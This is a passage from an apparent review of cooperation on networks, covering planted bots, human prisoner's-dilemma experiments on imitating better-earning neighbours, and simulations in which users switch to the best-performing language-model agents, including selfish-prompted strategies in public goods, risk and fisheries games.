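In the stag hunt, by contrast, the other agents went from almost no cooperation to full cooperation once about 15% of the population was fixed. This is a critical mass effect, like the one that committed minorities produce in models of opinions and conventions. It can occur in a stag hunt because each additional cooperator makes cooperating more worthwhile for the rest.

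Planted agents can do more in a prisoner's dilemma if they respond to what their neighbours do. In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) placed bots at random in a network of agents that follow the death-birth rule under weak selection. In the basic model, the other agents play with the bots but never copy them. Reciprocating bots treat each neighbour as it treats others, so a cooperator earns b − c from a bot and a defector earns nothing. Neutral bots give nothing to anyone.

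On a network where everyone has k neighbours, with b/c below k, cooperation is favoured if the share of reciprocating bots is above

$$p^* = \frac{k\,(c/b) - 1}{k - 1}$$

For neutral bots, the threshold is p* divided by c/b, which is always higher than p*. The network in the main example has 800 members with four neighbours each, and b/c is 3.5. Without bots, the formulas of Fu and colleagues give long-run cooperation of 42%.

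| Type of bot | Share needed to raise cooperation above 50% | Best share | Cooperation at the best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 17% | About 48% | 56% |
| Reciprocating | 5% | About 42% | 78% |

Neutral bots help because they take up places in the network, leaving each ordinary agent with fewer ordinary neighbours. Cooperation is easier to sustain with fewer neighbours, as the b/c > k condition suggests. But with too many bots, ordinary agents have hardly anyone to copy, and clusters of cooperators can't grow. Both types of bot therefore work best at an intermediate share.

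The best shares are far too large to count as "a few agents", although 5% might be feasible on an online platform. The formulas hold only under weak selection. Fu and colleagues ran further simulations with bots controlled by language models, including some that always cooperated and some placed at hubs. These simulations also showed a minimum share and a best share.

Fixed agents might also work by persuasion. In a simulated public goods game in *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026), a committed minority led an entire network to cooperate by continually sharing opinions in favour of cooperation. This changed the other agents' opinions, which then influenced their actions. This was a single illustrative simulation, so it shows that persuasion can work in the model but not how often it would.

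### Fixed players among people

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, had people play a ten-round game in networks of 24 positions, each with five neighbours. Computers played four of the positions, and each computer player contributed either everything in every round or nothing in every round. Suri and Watts did not tell the participants about the computer players.

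In the first 30 of these experiments, almost every participant had exactly one computer player as a neighbour. People contributed more when the computers contributed everything and less when the computers contributed nothing. This conditional cooperation was about equally strong in both directions, so the experiments give little sign of the asymmetry that Chen and Yu found on the grid.

In another 20 experiments, Suri and Watts put the four full contributors into two adjacent pairs. Participants with two of these contributors as neighbours contributed more than those with none, but less than those with one. They suggest that too many unconditional cooperators encourage free riding. Participants two steps away did not contribute more, so the effect did not spread through the network.

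These experiments do not test the copying models directly. Participants could see their neighbours' contributions but not their earnings, so they had no direct way to copy the most successful neighbour. Ten rounds may also be too few for a weak effect to spread.

### Why a helpful bot need not be fixed

Some problems need an agent that changes its behaviour. In a colouring task, for example, everyone has to choose a colour that none of their neighbours has chosen. Suppose four people stand in a line and choose between red and blue.

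| Step | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | Red | Blue | Blue | Red |
| Person 2 changes at random | Red | Red | Blue | Red |
| Person 1 responds | Blue | Red | Blue | Red |

At first, persons 2 and 3 clash, but neither can reduce their number of clashes by switching. Persons 1 and 4 have no clash, so they have no reason to switch. If person 2 switches anyway, they clash with person 1 instead, who can resolve the clash by switching too. A fixed agent in person 2's place could not have started this process. Fixing the wrong agents could also make the task impossible. If persons 1 and 4 always chose red, no choice by the other two would avoid every clash.

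In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (2017), Shirado and Christakis tested this idea on a colouring task with 4,000 people in 230 networks of 20. They added three bots to some of the networks, varying their positions and how randomly they behaved. Bots that were placed centrally and behaved slightly randomly cut the median time to a solution by 55.6%, and they helped most when the problem was hard. But everyone in a colouring task wants the same outcome. Random behaviour can free a group that is stuck, but it doesn't remove the temptation to defect in a social dilemma.

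In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) tested bots that help people change partners. The 896 participants played 30 rounds in groups of 16. In each round, cooperating cost a participant 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. A random 5% of pairs could also make or break a link.

Most groups also had 16 bots, each linked to one person. Some bots only played the game, and either always cooperated or copied their human neighbour's last move. The others always cooperated and offered their neighbour an extra chance to change a link, which raised the share of pairs with such a chance from 5% to 16%.

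| What the bots offered | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 30 |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A link change with a random person | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new link to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to drop a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

The bots that only played the game did not prevent the decline in cooperation, whether they always cooperated or copied their neighbour. Random offers kept cooperation steady, so part of the benefit came from having more opportunities to change partners. The type of offer also mattered a lot, because new links to cooperators gave defectors more people to exploit, while dropping defectors let cooperators form clusters in which they gradually earned more than defectors.

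Each condition had only eight groups. The groups in the last row happened to start below the average of 68% across the main conditions, so chance may account for part of their rise. They still finished 11 points above that average. The result also held when participants knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them.

A second experiment, with 128 more people, put one bot with five links in each group. If one of its neighbours defected, the bot dropped that person and linked to a cooperator. It offered each cooperating neighbour a chance to drop a defector or, if the neighbour had no links to defectors, a link to another cooperator. Cooperation was higher than in the groups without bots, although those groups came from the first experiment.

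In the later rounds, more than half of the bot's actions were offers of links to cooperators, the same kind of offer that had failed in the first experiment. The offers worked this time because the bot made them only to cooperators who had no defecting neighbours. To do this, the bot needed to know how its neighbours' neighbours had behaved, and participants had to be free to change partners. Shirado and Christakis did not test how accurate the bot's information has to be, or whether one bot would be enough in a larger group.

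## Do people and language models copy better-earning neighbours?

Most of the results so far assume that agents copy neighbours who earn more than they do. Two versions of one experiment provide evidence about this assumption. In 2012, more than a thousand people played a prisoner's dilemma on two large networks. In 2026, a team that included two of the original researchers repeated the game with language models instead of people.

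### People on two networks

*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment with 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain. Of these, 625 played on a grid where everyone had four neighbours, and the other 604 played on an uneven network where people had between 2 and 16. In each round, students chose either to cooperate with all their neighbours or to defect against all of them. Two cooperators earned 7 each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing. After each round, students saw what each neighbour had done and earned.

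If the students had copied the best earner, cooperation should have spread. On the grid, a cooperator on the straight edge of a cluster of cooperators has three cooperating neighbours and earns 21, while the defector opposite has one and earns 10. Models with hubs predicted that cooperation would do especially well on the uneven network.

Neither prediction came true. On both networks, cooperation started at about 60%, then fell quickly to about 40% and slowly to about 30%. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) gives averages over all 51 rounds of 36.8% on the grid and 40.5% on the uneven network. The original team attributes the small gap to slightly different starting levels. People with many neighbours did not cooperate significantly more or less than people with few.

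The students also played 59 rounds in which the software gave them new neighbours each time. Cooperation then averaged 29.2% on the grid and 32.2% on the uneven network. Fixed neighbours may have raised cooperation a little, but the same students played both parts one after the other, so the difference could also come from what they had learned.

The experiment's design may explain part of the missing hub effect. In the models, hubs attract imitators because they add up payoffs from many games. But the screen showed each neighbour's earnings rescaled to the viewer's own number of neighbours. A hub that defected against 16 neighbours, half of whom cooperated, would have earned 80, but a neighbour with two links would have seen 80/16 × 2 = 10. So even a student who wanted to copy the top earner had no special reason to copy a hub. The rescaling can't explain the decline on the grid, though,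 because everyone there had four neighbours, so it changed nothing.

### Responding to choices instead of earnings

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues then looked at what predicted each student's next choice. Students who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. Students who had just defected were less likely to cooperate, and their neighbours' choices had no clear effect; if anything, they cooperated less when more of their neighbours cooperated. The researchers call this pattern "moody" conditional cooperation because it depends on a person's own last move as well as their neighbours' moves.

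Earnings did not help predict choices. The researchers took the largest gap in earnings per link that each student could see between cooperators and defectors. Students who saw a large gap in favour of one action were no more likely to choose it. This is an average over students who behaved very differently. A few cooperated in more than 70% of rounds, and a sizeable group cooperated in less than 20%.

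The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much a student's own last move mattered. On the grid, students repeated their previous choice 64% of the time and switched 36% of the time. Over a long game, switches from cooperating to defecting must roughly balance switches back, so each kind made up about 18% of choices. Since students cooperated 36.8% of the time overall, they must have cooperated about 51% of the time after cooperating and 28% of the time after defecting.

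An invented rule that fits these numbers helps to explain why the two networks gave such similar results. Suppose a person who has just cooperated does so again with probability 0.45 + 0.15m, where m is the share of neighbours who cooperated, and a person who has just defected cooperates with probability 0.28. If cooperators are spread evenly through the population, and a share x of people cooperate in one round, the share in the next is

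$$x' = x\,(0.45 + 0.15x) + 0.28\,(1-x)$$

Starting from 60%, cooperation falls to 44%, then 38%, and settles at about 36%. The formula doesn't include earnings or number of neighbours, so a hub with 16 neighbours behaves the same way as a person with two.

Some of the same researchers had predicted this before the experiment. In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), they simulated a mix of cooperators, defectors and moody conditional cooperators, and found the same level of cooperation on very different networks. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) fitted the experiment's data with a different model, in which people weigh their own interest against conforming to a norm. Several rules can therefore produce the same overall decline, and we can't tell from the averages alone which one people follow.

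Behaviour also spread between neighbours in other experiments. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (2013) found that both cooperation and selfishness were contagious in fairly fixed networks. Where people had more control over their links, selfishness was still contagious but cooperation was not, because people were fairly likely to switch to cooperation whatever their neighbours did.

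### A laboratory test of b/c > k

*Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (Rand, Nowak and colleagues, 2014) found that a fixed network can sustain cooperation among people if b/c > k, where b/c is the benefit-to-cost ratio of cooperating and k is the number of neighbours each person has. This condition comes from models of agents that copy successful neighbours.

The participants sat on a virtual ring with one, two or three neighbours on each side. A cooperator paid 10 points per neighbour, and each neighbour received 20, 40 or 60 points, so the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c was 2, 4 or 6. After each round, participants saw their neighbours' choices and earnings.

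In the first experiment, 109 people recruited at Yale played 50 rounds in groups of about eight. Each person had two neighbours, and b/c was 6. In seven groups, everyone kept the same position, and cooperation stayed high. In the other six, the software shuffled positions every round, and cooperation declined.

The second experiment tested all nine combinations of b/c and k with 1,163 people online, in groups of about 24. Over the second half of the 15 rounds, cooperation was stable in the groups where b/c exceeded k and kept falling in the others. Groups with b/c equal to k did no better than groups with b/c below k. The difference between groups with b/c above k and the rest remained after Rand and colleagues controlled for b/c itself, so higher benefits alone did not explain it. Shuffling positions again made cooperation decline, even when b/c was above k.

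The pattern of earnings also fits the theory. In groups where b/c exceeded k, cooperators formed clusters, and defectors did not earn significantly more than cooperators. In the other groups, no clusters formed, and defectors earned clearly more.

This still does not prove that people copied high earners. Rand and colleagues point out that when b/c exceeds k, a cooperator needs only one cooperating neighbour to break even. With two neighbours and b/c = 6, a cooperator gives up 20 points and gets 60 back from a single cooperating neighbour. But with four neighbours and b/c = 2, a cooperator gives up 40 and gets only 20 back. People who keep cooperating as long as they don't lose points by it would also produce stable cooperation above the threshold, without looking at anyone else's earnings.

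### Switches that copying can't produce

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) set out to measure how people change strategy. According to Rand and colleagues, participants often switched to a strategy that none of their neighbours was playing, which a pure copier can never do. Such switches break up clusters, because a cooperator surrounded by other cooperators may defect.

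The rate of these switches seems to depend on the game. In the online experiment by Rand and colleagues, cooperators whose neighbours all cooperated switched to defection 14.1% of the time when b/c was at or below k, but 5.1% when it was above. At a rate of 5.1%, the theoretical threshold for b/c rises from 2 to 3.35 with two neighbours and from 4 to 4.99 with four. All the groups meant to exceed the threshold still did.

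*Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) analysed the decisions of 400 people on small grids. In 15 groups, people kept the same neighbours, and in 10 groups their neighbours changed after every interaction. The paper concluded that the way people update their strategies does not promote cooperation on networks.

### Showing and hiding earnings

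The most direct test of copying is to hide neighbours' earnings and see whether behaviour changes. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, did this with 144 people in nine groups of 16. Each group played 50 rounds on a 4 × 4 grid with wrapped edges. Players in five groups saw their neighbours' choices and earnings, while those in the other four saw only the choices.

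People who saw earnings tended to imitate neighbours who earned more, especially when the gap was larger. This contradicts Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' finding that earnings play no role.

It did not help cooperation, however. In both conditions, cooperation fell from about 50% to between 30% and 40%, and defectors earned more than cooperators, so imitating a high earner usually meant defecting. Grujić and Lenaerts's statistical model estimates that halfway through the game, people cooperated about 40% of the time without information on earnings and 33% with it. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the model treats 7,200 decisions by 144 people as if they were independent. Participants' individual cooperation rates did not differ significantly between the conditions.

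People also differ in what they choose to look at. In the first part of the experiment by van den Berg and colleagues, participants could pay a small amount to see what others in their group had chosen or earned. Of the 145 who asked for information in all three kinds of social game, 69 consistently looked mainly at choices and 23 mainly at earnings. The other 53 varied from game to game.

People who looked at others' earnings tended to switch actions if the opposite action had earned much more, whether they had just cooperated or defected. If the gap was small, they usually didn't switch. Van den Berg and colleagues put simplified versions of these habits into a simulation, and the difference between the groups was enough to explain why those who looked at earnings cooperated less.

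If only a minority of the 1,229 students paid attention to others' success, their behaviour could be hard to detect in the average. That might explain why Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found no effect of earnings, but nobody has tested this by sorting the students by what they looked at.

### How far the results agree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of games. Rand and colleagues calculate that most earlier experiments did not satisfy b/c > k, where b/c is the ratio of the benefit of cooperation to its cost and k is the number of neighbours. Traulsen and colleagues used b/c = 3 with four neighbours, and Suri and Watts used an effective b/c of 2.67 with five, so the theory predicts no stable cooperation in either case.

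Grujić and Lenaerts, by contrast, chose payoffs that satisfied the condition b/c > k, with b/c = 5 and four neighbours. They expected cooperation of 45% to 60% and took the lower result as evidence against Rand and colleagues. But the condition is exact only for very large networks. The formula for finite networks given earlier, (N − 2)/(N/k − 2), gives a much higher threshold for a group of 16.

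| Experiment | People per network | Neighbours | Threshold for that size | b/c | Stable cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rand and colleagues, laboratory | About 8 | 2 | About 3 | 6 | Yes |
| Rand and colleagues, online | About 24 | 2 | 2.2 | 4 or 6 | Yes |
| Rand and colleagues, online | About 24 | 4 | 5.5 | 6 | Yes |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 7 | 5 | No |
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues, grid | 625 | 4 | About 4 | 5.67 | No |

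The two online rows share one result because Rand and colleagues tested stability across all their favourable games together. The table's entry for the grid of 625 uses their method of converting payoffs that don't reduce to a simple benefit and cost.

With the correct threshold, the theory predicts the decline that Grujić and Lenaerts observed. The formula assumes weak selection and agents much simpler than people, so the agreement may be partly luck. Still, their experiment is weaker evidence against the theory than it first appears.

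Cooperation declined on the large grid even though its b/c was well above the threshold, and this remains unexplained. Rand and colleagues note that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues ran each network only once, so there are just two independent observations despite the large number of students. They also suggest that teenagers may have experimented more than older participants. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that cooperation would have survived with more groups or older players.

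Kirchkamp and Nagel (2007) also found no stable cooperation in an experiment with b/c = 5 and four neighbours. They did not tell participants the payoffs, so people may have switched strategies often just to find out how the game worked.

*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, a more recent paper, also found that cooperation declined on fixed networks. Cooperation started at about 70% across all conditions and fell to 42.8% by round 15 in groups that could not change their links.

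### The same game with language models

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues gave the 2012 game to nine open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. They kept the original networks, payoffs and number of rounds. In each run, every agent was a separate copy of the same model.

Before each round, an agent received a message with its neighbours' last choices and rescaled earnings, its own last choice and earnings, and the goal of maximising its own earnings. The two actions had colour names so that a model would be less likely to recognise the prisoner's dilemma. The message also said that the neighbours were human, which substantially affected behaviour. Unlike people, the agents had no memory of earlier rounds.

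On the grid, the models differed greatly in how much they cooperated, with Qwen3 32B cooperating most. Versions of Llama whose alignment training had been altered behaved differently from the originals. Some of the recorded differences could come from formatting, because the program counted an agent as cooperating if it failed ten times to give a readable answer. This did not happen with Llama 4, whose average was closest to the human one.

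The researchers used Llama 4 for most of the remaining comparisons. They chose it because it matched the human average on the grid, so that match is weak evidence that it behaves like people. The table gives average cooperation, with the standard deviation between individuals in brackets.

| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, same neighbours | 36.8% (17.0) | 29.1% (6.9) |
| Uneven, same neighbours | 40.5% (15.8) | 31.4% (14.8) |
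| Grid, new neighbours each round | 29.2% (20.9) | 23.8% (4.7) |
| Uneven, new neighbours each round | 32.2% (20.9) | 36.1% (8.9) |

Like the people, the agents cooperated at similar rates on the two fixed networks, with cooperation dropping early and then becoming more stable. But in three of the four cases, cooperation rates varied far less among agents than among people. Some people nearly always cooperate and some nearly always defect, whereas most Llama 4 agents on the grid cooperated about equally often. Qwen3 agents also varied too little, and giving the Llama 4 agents different levels of randomness did not make them vary enough.

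The agents also followed a different rule. The calculation used above for the students on the grid gives these approximate rates of cooperation on the fixed networks:

| | After cooperating | After defecting |
|---|---|---|
| People, grid | 51% | 28% |
| Llama 4, grid | 28% | 30% |
| People, uneven network | 53% | 32% |
| Llama 4, uneven network | 37% | 29% |

On the grid, an agent's last move made almost no difference overall to whether it cooperated next, while people were nearly twice as likely to cooperate after cooperating as after defecting. The agents did respond to their neighbours, often more strongly than people did. For a given share of cooperating neighbours on the grid, the agents' probability of cooperating differed from people's by an average of 39 percentage points after a cooperative move and 22 points after a defection.

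Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also replaced some agents with players that chose at random. With 20% random players on the grid, the 39-point difference fell to 25, and with 90% it fell to 3. People who have just cooperated do so again about half the time, and random choice happens to produce the same rate. The smaller difference doesn't mean that the population reasoned more like people, since random players ignore their neighbours.

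The study shows that one model can produce a human-like average while following a different rule. The agents could see their neighbours' earnings, but the researchers did not test whether they copied the high earners, so it is unclear whether earnings were part of that rule. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Personalities and hubs

*NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025) used much smaller networks of 50 agents, all running on the small model Llama 3.2 3B. Each agent had a prompt describing one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. It could treat each neighbour differently, and it saw its history with that neighbour and how its other neighbours had recently behaved, but not what they had earned.

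When agents played in pairs, those prompted with "feeling" personalities cooperated 76% of the time, and those prompted with "thinking" personalities 22%. On networks, cooperation was highest when every agent had four neighbours in a regular arrangement. It tended to fall as Qiu replaced local links with random ones, and scale-free networks were generally in between. The people in the 2012 experiment, by contrast, cooperated about equally on both networks.

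On scale-free networks, Qiu also changed the personalities of the hubs, which made up about 10% of the agents. This raised cooperation from 28% to 67%. Hubs play many of the games, so some of the increase may come from their own choices. The other agents had no earnings to compare, so the rest must come from their responses to what the hubs did. Paying a hub more would not have made them more likely to copy it.

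Experiments that hide payoffs, such as this one and Ilami and Heydari's, can measure how language models respond to actions, but they can't show whether a model would copy a better-earning neighbour if it could see the payoffs.

### Rewards that rely on copying

Paying a few agents so that they look successful works in a network where agents copy better-earning neighbours. But if people respond mainly to their neighbours' choices rather than their earnings, almost nobody will copy the paid agents. The outside party then has to pay the people whose behaviour it wants to change, and it can't expect the change to spread far.

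As an illustration, suppose people follow the invented rule from earlier, and the outside party pays a random half of them to cooperate, which raises their chance of cooperating by 10 percentage points in every situation. The paid half settles at about 50% cooperation, up from 36%, and the unpaid half goes from 36.1% to 36.6%. Even if people who have just cooperated responded twice as strongly to their neighbours, the unpaid half would gain only about one percentage point.

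A reward can still work by changing people's own incentives. In Grujić and Lenaerts' game, a person with four neighbours always earns 4 points less per round by cooperating than by defecting. A reward of more than 4 points for cooperating makes it the better choice for the recipient, whether or not others copy them. Rewarded cooperators also earn more than defectors with equally cooperative neighbours, so the minority who watch earnings would often see a reason to cooperate too.

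With a smaller payment, showing people what others earn could do harm, because defectors would still tend to earn more and people who imitate high earners would copy them. An outside party that wants to rely on copying should therefore close the earnings gap before it publicises earnings.

An outside party can cheaply test the assumption on language models before it spends money on steering them. It can show a model the same neighbourhood twice, raise only one cooperating neighbour's earnings the second time, and see whether the model becomes more likely to cooperate. It would have to repeat the test for every model and prompt it plans to use, because Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found that models differed greatly and that telling agents their neighbours were human had a substantial effect.

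## When users switch to the AI agents that perform best

Successful strategies can spread through a population of language models even if the models never copy their neighbours, because users can replace their agents. Someone whose shopping agent keeps getting worse deals than a colleague's agent may switch to the colleague's model and instructions. In this case the users do the copying, and the agents are the strategies that spread or die out.

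### Strategies written in advance

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated users switching to the agents that perform best. Most experiments prompt a language model for each move, but Willis and colleagues had each model describe a complete strategy and turn it into a computer program. One request then produces an agent for a whole game, which makes large groups practical, and anyone can read the program before using it.

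The first version of the study, from February 2026, covers six models. Each wrote 512 strategies for each of two attitudes, "collective" and "exploitative", without being given definitions of those words. A revised version from May keeps only Claude Haiku 4.5 from the original six and adds the newer Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. It also replaces "exploitative" with milder words such as "selfish" and "opportunistic".

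The programs play three games of 20 rounds. After each round they learn how many of the others cooperated, but not which ones.

- **Public goods game:** each cooperator puts 1 unit into the shared pool, which doubles.
- **Collective risk game:** if at least half the group contributes, everyone receives 2. Defectors also keep 1, whatever happens.
- **Fisheries game:** a defector catches twice as much as a cooperator. If everyone cooperates, the stock recovers fully each round. If everyone defects, it is gone after one round.

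In the public goods game, a typical collective program written by Claude starts by cooperating and keeps cooperating as long as at least half of the others do. A typical selfish program written by GPT-5.4 Mini defects in the first two rounds and the last. In between, it cooperates only if at least half of the others cooperated in each of the previous two rounds.

### One generation, step by step

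Suppose Ana uses Claude with a collective instruction and Ben uses GPT with a selfish one. In the revised version, a generation works like this:

1. Ana and Ben each get a program from the pool that their model wrote under their chosen attitude.
2. The simulation repeatedly draws random groups of 4 or 64 users, whose programs play the game. It scales each user's average payoff to lie between 0 and 1. Say that Ana scores 0.4 and Ben 0.7.
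3. Ana compares herself with Ben. Under the Fermi rule with β = 1, she copies him with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.3)), or 57%. If Ben had compared himself with Ana, he would have copied her with probability 43%.
4. If Ana copies Ben, she takes over both his model and his attitude. She can't keep Claude and adopt only the selfish instruction.
5. Occasionally, at a rate of 0.25%, a choice changes at random, so a combination that has died out can return.

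A 57% chance is only slightly better than a coin toss, but if every user made one such comparison per generation and the gap stayed at 0.3, Ben's combination would grow from 10% of users to 90% in about 30 generations.

### Which combinations take over

The February version used a harsher rule. The 64 users with the highest payoffs, out of 512, kept their choices. Each of the others copied a user chosen with probability proportional to payoff, with a 10% chance of a random change. Willis and colleagues ran each case 100 times and recorded the most common combination at the end.

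With groups of 64, an exploitative combination won every run of every game, and it was nearly always Claude's. With groups of four, exploitative combinations won every run of the public goods and collective risk games, but collective combinations won every run of the fisheries game. No combination in the groups of four reached 75% of users within 200 generations, so the winners there only had the largest share of users.

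The next table gives results for the revised version, with each agent playing 16 games per generation (playing four games gave similar results). Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest.

| Game | Group size | Users with a collective instruction | Welfare | Most common combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 63% | Selfish Claude and selfish Gemini (26% each) |
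| Public goods | 64 | 10% | 4% | Selfish GPT (66%) |
| Collective risk | 4 | 19% | 57% | Selfish Claude (37%) |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% | Selfish GPT (79%) |
| Fisheries | 4 | 54% | 90% | Collective and selfish Gemini (42% each) |
| Fisheries | 64 | 20% | 14% | Selfish Claude (36%) |

The 23% in the collective risk game is slightly below the 24% that universal defection scores. The lowest possible payoff comes from a group in which just under half contribute and get nothing for it. Universal defection scores higher than that because no contributions are wasted.

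The two versions differ in their models, wording, copying rule and mutation rate, so it is hard to say why small groups did better in the second. Large groups do badly in both versions because their payoffs favour defection more strongly. In the public goods game, a cooperator gets back half of its unit in a group of four, but only 3% in a group of 64. In the fisheries game, a lone defector among three constant cooperators depletes the stock so much that the defector averages 2.3 per round, only a little more than the 2 it would earn by cooperating. Among 63 constant cooperators, a lone defector hardly affects the stock and averages about 3.9.

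Chance also helps cooperation when groups are small. A random group of four sometimes consists entirely of collective agents, which almost never happens in a random group of 64. An all-collective group earns far more than an all-selfish one, so others imitate its members.

Stronger selection generally reduced the share of collective users. With β raised to 4, their share in groups of 64 fell to 6% or less in all three games. But in fisheries groups of four, welfare rose to 94% even though only 12% of users were collective. Most users had switched to selfish Gemini, whose programs in this game conserve the fish stock fairly well when the group is small. A user's instruction therefore doesn't fully predict how the agent behaves.

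### The same question in two-player games

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) found a more hopeful result with the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The study applied the method of *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), which shares some authors with the large-group study, to four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in response to three styles of prompt. Twelve agents then played one another in pairs, and higher-scoring attitudes gradually replaced the others until only one was left.

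When all three attitudes started with four agents each, aggression took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Cooperation won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and neutral strategies narrowly led in the other two.

Aggression fails here because a program can retaliate against one particular opponent. With Claude's strategies under the basic prompt, an aggressive agent earned about 1.9 per round from cooperative agents, while cooperative agents earned almost 3 from each other. But in the large public goods game, a program that stops contributing hurts everyone in the group, including the other cooperators. This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' results, though Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the cause is the number of agents or the way selection works.

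The cooperative result was also fragile. When eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive and each move had a 10% chance of being flipped by mistake, aggression won 52% to 77% of runs. Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its own strategy also helped aggression. For Claude, it raised the share of runs that aggression won from 2% to 23% when the starting split was equal and there were no mistakes. The 2025 paper had already found that this kind of rewriting made aggressive strategies perform better.

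### What has changed since 2024

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early experiment of this kind. Twelve agents played a donor game, in which one agent gives up some of its resources and its partner receives twice that amount. Agents saw how generous their partner had recently been, and no two agents met twice. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The process ran for ten generations. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that the break between generations can be seen as the point when users with poorly performing agents switch to new ones.

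Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet became reliably more generous on average, though it succeeded in just three of five runs. Initial generosity seemed to matter. Agents in the successful runs gave away 50% to 54% of their resources in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the failed runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved little, and GPT-4o became less generous.

Selection may not have caused these changes. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* that a model may tend to make strategies more or less generous whenever it rewrites them. Vallinder and Hughes had no comparison group in which survival was random, so they could not separate the effect of this tendency from the effect of copying successful strategies.

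Newer models have changed the ranking. OpenAI's model was the least cooperative of the three in 2024, but GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four that Zúñiga Bolívar tested. Given a selfish instruction, GPT-5.4 Mini also took over the large public goods groups more often than any other model. A provider's reputation from one game is therefore a poor guide to how its models will fare in another.

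Willis and colleagues conclude from their February results that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes for society when users ask them to put their own gain first. This may be partly because newer models follow instructions more closely. Mistral 7B, an older model, wrote almost the same strategies under both attitudes, so an exploitative instruction could hardly make its outcomes worse.

### Why a model that does well with itself can lose

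Developers often test a model by letting copies of it play together. In the February version, DeepSeek R1 did best in the public goods game when tested this way, with good results even when every user asked for exploitation. Exploitative Claude did worst, earning the minimum payoff of universal defection. But when users could choose between the models, exploitative Claude won all 100 runs. DeepSeek's exploitative programs would cooperate, which helps when they play each other but benefits defectors in mixed groups.

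Two of the typical programs described earlier show the same thing on a smaller scale. If one selfish GPT program joins three collective Claude programs, the GPT program defects in rounds 1, 2 and 20 and cooperates in the rest.

| Group of four | Selfish GPT earns per round | Collective Claude earns per round |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude programs | – | 2.00 |
| Three Claude, one GPT | 2.08 | 1.93 |
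| Four GPT programs | 1.00 | – |

A user who compares agents within the mixed group sees GPT agents earning more than the others and has a reason to switch to GPT. If everyone switches, their earnings fall by half, because each GPT program waits for the others to cooperate first.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that the winner can also depend on how many other groups users can look at. In the game, six agents start with 40 units each and may contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If they contribute less than 120 units in total, they risk losing everything they have left. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost always contributes exactly its fair share of 20 units. Qwen3-235B usually contributes its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last.

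Suppose one Qwen agent plays with five Gemini agents that each pay 20. The group collects 118 and misses the target. If the risk of losing everything is 90%, each Gemini agent keeps 2 units on average and the Qwen agent keeps 2.2. All six would have kept 20 if the Qwen agent had made its last payment. Yet if these six are the whole population, the Qwen agent earns the most, so users copy it.

If a seventh agent, also Gemini, joins the population, each game leaves one agent out. A Gemini agent then avoids Qwen in one-sixth of its games and keeps 20 in those, which raises its average to 5, so users now have a reason to copy Gemini. In the full simulation with all five models, Huynh and colleagues found that the favourite changed from Qwen to Gemini at seven or eight agents when the risk was moderate or high. With six agents and a 90% risk, only 47% of games reached the target when users switched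 to the best-performing models, compared with 76% when they picked models at random.

A larger population therefore helped cooperation in this game, because with more groups to compare it is easier to notice that cooperative groups earn more. Larger groups harmed cooperation in the games of Willis and colleagues, because a defector in a larger group can more easily escape the consequences of its behaviour. A larger population did not always make a difference, since at low risk Qwen won in both small and large populations.

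### How real users might differ

In all these simulations, agents meet partners at random or play everyone. Real agents will probably deal repeatedly with the same suppliers, customers or colleagues. If users also copy their neighbours, collective agents could form clusters and survive, as cooperators do on some networks. Nobody has tested this with the strategies from these studies. The network of users who copy one another might also differ from the network of agents that play together.

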